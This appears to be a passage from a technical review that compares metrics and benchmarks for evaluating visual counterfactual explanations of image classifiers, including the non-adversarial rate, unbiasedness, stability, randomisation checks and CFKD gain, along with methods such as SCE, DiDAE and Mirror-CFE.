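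The classifier need not use the planted cue, so its reliance has to be measured. On images where the two cues point to different labels, let $R_{true}$ be the share in which the classifier follows the stronger cue. Let $R_{actual}$ be the share of counterfactuals in which that cue changes at least as much as the other. The 2025 paper reports the ratio of the two, and the 2026 paper turns it into a score that penalises deviations in either direction:

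$$r=\frac{R_{actual}}{R_{true}},\qquad \text{unbiasedness}=e^{-|\ln r|}.$$

Suppose a classifier follows the background in 80% of the conflicts. If the background dominates the change in 40% of the counterfactuals, $r$ and the score are both 0.5. If the background dominates in all of them, $r$ is 1.25 and the score is 0.8.

On Square, where the classifier relied on the background, the ratio was 0 for DiME, 0.07 for its faster successor FastDiME and 0.37 for ACE.

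The score compares two averages, so a method could do well by changing the background in the right share of images, even if they are the wrong images. It also covers only two cues, so adding lipstick to every face would not affect it. In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had already objected to CelebA as a benchmark because its labels don't fully describe the pictures and some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. They built a synthetic data set whose labels describe each image completely, so any extra change alters a labelled property.

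The 2026 paper also used a planted cue to test its own method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE). DiDAE represents an image using a dictionary of learned features, changes one feature at a time and generates the result with a diffusion model. The researchers filtered photographs of fireboats and lifeboats so that a water jet predicted "fireboat". DiDAE ranked the water jet first among the features that changed the classifier's answer.

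The ranking depended on checking the generated images. When the researchers changed only the image's code, editing another feature, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", flipped a simplified copy of the classifier 309 times. After the images were generated, only 4 of these edits both flipped the real classifier and visibly changed the intended feature, as measured by encoding the new image again. For the water jet, 92 of 444 edits met both conditions. Attribute-informed perturbation does not include this check.

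### Flips that carry over to a second classifier

The non-adversarial rate (NA) tests whether a flip depends on accidents in one network's weights. Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate the target classifier, starting from different random weights, and run it on the same counterfactuals:

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals that flip both classifiers}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the target classifier}}.$$

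If 80 of 100 attempts flip the target classifier's prediction and 60 of those also flip the second network's, the non-adversarial rate (NA) is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The non-adversarial flip rate divides by all 100 attempts instead, which gives 60%. Both are worth reporting, because a method that rarely flips the target classifier can still have a perfect NA. On Square, ACE flipped the prediction for only 3.4% of the images and had an NA of 100%.

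Noise tuned to one network's weights usually fails this test, but an extra change can help a counterfactual pass. If the second network relies slightly on lipstick, adding lipstick along with a smile makes that network more likely to change its prediction too, even if the target classifier ignores lipstick. The 2026 results for a blond-hair classifier are consistent with this. The diffusion autoencoder (DAE), an older method that changes hair colour, gender and make-up together, scored 95.4% on NA but only 24.0% on unbiasedness.

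The test can also reject a faithful picture. Suppose the target classifier labels anyone in front of a bright green wall "smiling". The second network is trained on the target's outputs for ordinary photographs, few of which show green walls, so it may never learn this association. The test would then count a counterfactual that turns the wall green as adversarial, even though it reveals a real fault in the target.

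Counterfactuals that change a single cue are also at a disadvantage. If a classifier uses hair colour and gender about equally and only the hair changes, gender still supports the old label, and Bender and colleagues say the outcome is close to a coin toss. They give this as one reason DiDAE's non-adversarial flip rate on blond hair was 58.9%, compared with 96.5% for a method that often added masks and textures to the faces. They also point out that a pattern that could fool every classifier trained on the same data would pass the test.

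### Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

The method with the 96.5% is Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which the 2025 paper introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train a smoother copy of the target classifier, whose output changes less erratically from one image to the next.
2. Follow the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, which filters out unrealistic changes.
3. After each step, restore the original pixels wherever the picture has changed little.
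4. Stop when the target classifier itself changes its answer.
5. Search again with the features already changed locked, so that the next counterfactual has to use others.

The 2025 comparison scored SCE against ACE, DiME and FastDiME, and discussed DiVE without scoring it. SCE had the highest NA in four of the six combinations of data and classifier, and ACE had the highest in the other two. For blond hair, SCE reached 97.8%, compared with 80.4% for ACE, 64.1% for DiME and 52.3% for FastDiME.

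The comparison is biased in SCE's favour, because SCE searches with one copy of the target classifier and NA scores the result with another. Zeid and Bender (2026), who present a later version of the method in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, state that they trained the scoring network in a similar way to the one that guides the search. On blond hair, NA rose from 44.4% to 86.7% when the smooth copy's gradient replaced the target classifier's own. Some of this gain could come from the resemblance between the two copies. But SmoothGrad, which needs no copy because it averages the target classifier's own gradients over noisy versions of the image, reached 80.0%, so most of the gain probably comes from smoothing.

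Bender and colleagues removed each part of SCE in turn and tested the result on Square. Without the smooth copy, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%, so the search had stalled much as it does in a VAE's latent space. Without the diffusion model, NA fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

Locking the features is useful because one picture can leave out half of a rule, as the experiments with DISSECT showed. But for smiles, one of SCE's two counterfactuals drew a black outline around the face and left the smile unchanged. Bender and colleagues count this as a second way to reduce the smile. It might equally be a pattern that fools several classifiers, and we can't tell which from NA.

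### Stability around the counterfactual

A trustworthy flip should survive small variations in the picture. With a generator $G$ and a counterfactual code $z^*$, one can take $M$ small random steps $\xi_m$ in latent space and count how many of the resulting images keep the desired label $y^*$:

$$S=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\big[f(G(z^*+\xi_m))=y^*\big].$$

If the decision boundary is flat, the code lies a distance $d$ beyond it, and the steps are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the expected value of $S$ is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 54% at $d=0.1\sigma$ and 98% at $d=2\sigma$. The xGEMs search stops as soon as the label switches, so its counterfactuals would score little more than half even if they changed exactly the right feature. Moving further along the same path raises the score, even if the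 path adds lipstick along with a smile. Stability scores are therefore higher for larger changes, whether or not those changes are faithful.

*Looking in the mirror* uses a simpler version of this test. It blurs each counterfactual and runs the classifier again, assuming that blur destroys imperceptible noise but preserves visible changes. The paper also tested images made with PGD, a standard adversarial attack. On MNIST, blurring reduced the share of these images with the desired label from 100% to 74%. On blood cell images the share stayed at 99%, so the test is a poor detector of adversarial examples.

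Blurring can also change the label for reasons unrelated to noise. After blurring, the share of REVISE's MNIST images with the desired label rose from 2% to 15%. If a classifier judges age by fine wrinkles, blurring removes the wrinkles that a faithful counterfactual added.

### Alignment with the gradient

If $\Delta$ is the change in the picture and $w$ is the gradient of the classifier's score, their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign:

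$$A=\frac{|\Delta^{\top}w|}{\|\Delta\|\,\|w\|}.$$

If a classifier uses only smiles, then $w=(1,0)$ for smile and lipstick. A counterfactual that raises the smile by two units and lipstick by one has an alignment of $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$, compared with 1 for a change in the smile alone. A counterfactual can therefore score high despite making a sizeable extra change.

The result also depends on the space one measures it in. In pixels, a step straight along the gradient scores a perfect 1, but it usually looks like faint noise. In the latent space of a linear decoder, the shortest successful move also scores 1, because it follows the gradient with respect to the code, even though it adds lipstick to the picture. Only comparing attributes reveals the problem, and that requires knowing how strongly the classifier responds to each attribute, which the explanation was supposed to show. Bender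 and colleagues (2026) name alignment as a condition of faithfulness, but their benchmark uses the unbiasedness score instead.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

This check comes from research on heat maps. It replaces the target classifier's trained weights with random ones, runs the explanation method again, and compares the new change with the old:

$$\rho=\frac{|\Delta_{trained}^{\top}\Delta_{random}|}{\|\Delta_{trained}\|\,\|\Delta_{random}\|}.$$

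If a generator adds the same smile for the trained classifier and a randomised one, $\rho$ is 1, and the picture can't be explaining what the trained classifier learned. A low value shows that the classifier influences the picture, but not that every change in it is faithful. Suppose the trained classifier uses only smiles, and its counterfactual changes smile, lipstick and background brightness by (2, 1, 0). The randomised classifier responds to brightness, and its counterfactual changes them by (0, 0, 3). Then $\rho$ is 0 and the method passes, even though it changed the lipstick, which the trained classifier doesn't use.

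Cohen and colleagues ran a version of this check when they tested Latent Shift with random weights. Repeating an explanation takes little compute with Latent Shift and xGEMs, because neither needs a new generator for a new classifier. Progressive exaggeration and StylEx would need a new generator trained for every randomised classifier. A random network may also give nearly the same output for every image, and then there may be no flips to compare. The benchmarks for SCE, SCE-LITE-HQ, DiDAE and Mirror-CFE do not include this check among their scores.

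### Can the pictures repair the classifier?

Another kind of test asks whether a developer could use the counterfactuals to remove a fault. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher looks at each counterfactual that flipped the classifier. In most experiments the teacher is a network trained without the spurious correlation. If the feature that defines the label has really changed, the picture is discarded. If only a spurious cue has changed, the picture joins the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again. The gain is the share of errors that disappear:

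$$\mathrm{Gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{after}-\mathrm{Acc}_{before}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{before}}.$$

The test images lack the planted correlation, so a classifier that still relies on the spurious cue does badly on them. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the errors, which is a gain of 50%.

Bender and colleagues consider gain their most important measure because they think a classifier learns nothing from an edit without visible meaning. But the scores for the same methods on Square changed a lot between the 2025 and 2026 papers.

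| Method | NA, 2025 | NA, 2026 | Gain, 2025 | Gain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 100.0% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| DiME | 28.4% | 32.7% | 9.3% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | 36.7% | 41.1% | −3.3% | 66.3% |
| SCE | 96.1% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| DiDAE | – | 84.3% | – | 77.0% |

SCE scored highest both times, but DiME went from nearly useless in the first evaluation to removing two thirds of the errors in the second. The 2026 figures are averages over four training runs, and the standard deviation of ACE's gain was as large as its mean. The set-up details evidently matter as much as the choice of method, so small differences in gain mean little.

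Gain and NA can also rank methods differently. Zeid and Bender tested a hair-colour classifier trained on data in which the blond people were mostly women and the dark-haired people mostly men. DiME had the lowest NA (19.5%) but the highest gain (21.7%), while SCE had an NA of 98.9% and a gain of 15.0%. Either some of the flips that failed to carry over contained useful changes, or the classifier can learn from pictures that explain it badly. The second is quite possible, because adding random lipstick to training faces could make a classifier more robust without showing what it relied on before. Extra examples did improve robustness for attribute-informed perturbation.

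Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting classifiers. They used little data with very strong spurious correlations, which they also kept in the validation data, as would happen in practice. CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. Unlike the other four methods, it doesn't need labels showing which images contain the spurious cue. An automatic tool for producing such labels worked poorly when the cue was complex or the exceptions were rare. The study supports the claim that counterfactual images contain usable information about a classifier's faults, though Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Because the study compares correction methods, it doesn't show which generator makes the most faithful images.

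### Mirror-CFE: starting from the classifier's own features

Separate encoders are one source of unfaithfulness, because they may describe an image by features that the classifier doesn't use. *Looking in the mirror* introduces Mirror-CFE, which takes its code from the target classifier. The last layer of an image classifier usually computes a linear score for each class from a list of features $z$. Let $w$ be the difference between the weights of the target class and those of the original class, and $b$ the difference between their constants. The boundary between the two classes is the flat surface $w^{\top}z+b=0$, which Mirror-CFE treats as a mirror. It moves the features straight towards the boundary and out on the other side:

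$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w^{\top}z+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

The printed formula omits one division by the length of $w$. Substituting $z_k$ into the boundary equation gives $(1-2k)(w^{\top}z+b)$. At $k=0.5$ the two classes are equally probable, and at $k=1$ the features are reflected across the boundary, which swaps the two classes' probabilities. This method needs no search, and the step moves along the classifier's weight vector $w$ without the covariance $\Sigma$ that distorts latent search.

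A decoder trained with a GAN's adversarial loss then turns $z_k$ into a picture. The generator can again influence the result at this step, since it may still add lipstick when the features encode only a smile.

The classifier's features also lack much of the detail needed to draw a sharp image, so Mirror-CFE passes details from the classifier's earlier layers to the decoder. A mask confines most changes to regions that contribute to the two classes' scores. An early version with an ordinary penalty on distance from the query learned to add invisible noise, so Mirror-CFE replaces that penalty with a loss that keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between their features.

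The Mirror-CFE paper measures faithfulness by running the classifier on the finished picture and comparing its confidence with the confidence intended for $z_k$. The average difference was between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points on three data sets. This confirms that the decoder produces pictures with the requested score, but adversarial noise could produce that score too. The paper describes some of the clothing and blood cell pictures just past the boundary as adversarial, and the effect faded only as $k$ approached 1. Its table reports the faithfulness measure only for Mirror-CFE, with no other methods for comparison.

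In a comparison of validity, Mirror-CFE changed the classifier's label for at least 99% of the small images, as did C3LT, which transforms codes for a pretrained generator. REVISE changed between 2% and 19%, although it changed every label in Lenkiewicz and colleagues' test on CelebA. REVISE still had the best FID on MNIST, at 1.96, because its pictures had hardly changed. On portraits, where the task was to open or close the mouth, C3LT changed the label for every image and Mirror-CFE for 94%. Mirror-CFE had a much better FID, 8.8 against 35.3, and preserved identity better.

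### GANs and VAEs beside diffusion models

Diffusion models now produce most new counterfactual images, but no common benchmark shows how much more faithful these are than images from GANs and VAEs. The SCE, SCE-LITE-HQ and DiDAE papers score only methods based on diffusion or the closely related flow models, while the Mirror-CFE paper scores VAE and GAN methods but no diffusion method. Rodríguez and colleagues compared xGEMs, DiVE and progressive exaggeration on CelebA, but no benchmark has scored xGEMs, attribute-informed perturbation, progressive exaggeration, StylEx and counterfactual generative networks together. Counterfactual generative networks could not be included in an ordinary comparison anyway, because they have no encoder for a query image.

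GANs and VAEs still have a speed advantage. A trained GAN explainer generates a counterfactual in one pass, while the diffusion methods SCE and DiME need about 50 seconds per CelebA image on a fast GPU. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), who propose a faster diffusion method called MaskDiME, describe existing ones as often slow and imprecise about where to make changes. DiDAE removes most of the delay by editing the latent code without a search, producing about 14 CelebA images per second.

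Better generators can reduce the number of changes that a method misses. SCE-LITE-HQ uses large pretrained models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, and works on portraits 1,024 pixels wide. At that size it can change a person's eye colour, a detail that FastDiME lost at a lower resolution. On Camelyon17, SCE-LITE-HQ's gain was 47.9%, compared with 22.2% for SCE, perhaps because its generator had learned from more varied tissue images. But a method may fail to change a feature even when its generator can draw it, as DiME did with the background on Square.

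Extra changes are harder to prevent, because a generator that has seen more photographs has also learned more correlations. When SCE-LITE-HQ explained a classifier of blond hair, it changed eye colour along with hair colour. The extra change could have come from the generator, Stable Diffusion 3, which has surely learned that blue eyes and blond hair go together in photographs. The picture alone therefore can't show whether the classifier uses eye colour, although Zeid and Bender conclude that SCE-LITE-HQ identified blue eyes as a confounding attribute. Changing only the eye colour in a real portrait and running the classifier again would test this.

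Restricting the edit to a small region helps in some cases. In one example from *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (2026), a cheetah loses the spots behind its mouth while most of the animal stays the same. The paper shows each counterfactual beside the model's reconstruction of the original and a map of the differences, so the viewer doesn't mistake reconstruction errors for part of the explanation. Restricting the region can prevent changes to the background, but it can't separate a smile from lipstick, because both are in the same place.

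Even a generator that edits one feature at a time can change more than intended. When DiDAE altered the "tracks" feature in photographs of railway cars, it often redrew the whole scene, sometimes without any car, and the classifier still labeled the empty track a freight car. A viewer notices a missing car but would not suspect a convincing change to the eyes in a portrait, so a better generator can make unintended changes harder to catch.

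The opposite risk is an edit that makes sense to people but doesn't reflect how the classifier decides. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) used a pretrained diffusion editor to make step-by-step changes chosen for their meaning, without access to the classifier's weights. Its human evaluation found a gap between how people reason about the images and how the classifiers behave. Bender and colleagues propose a blinded study in which people judge unselected counterfactuals from every method, because none of their automatic measures of image quality can distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial pattern that transfers to other classifiers.
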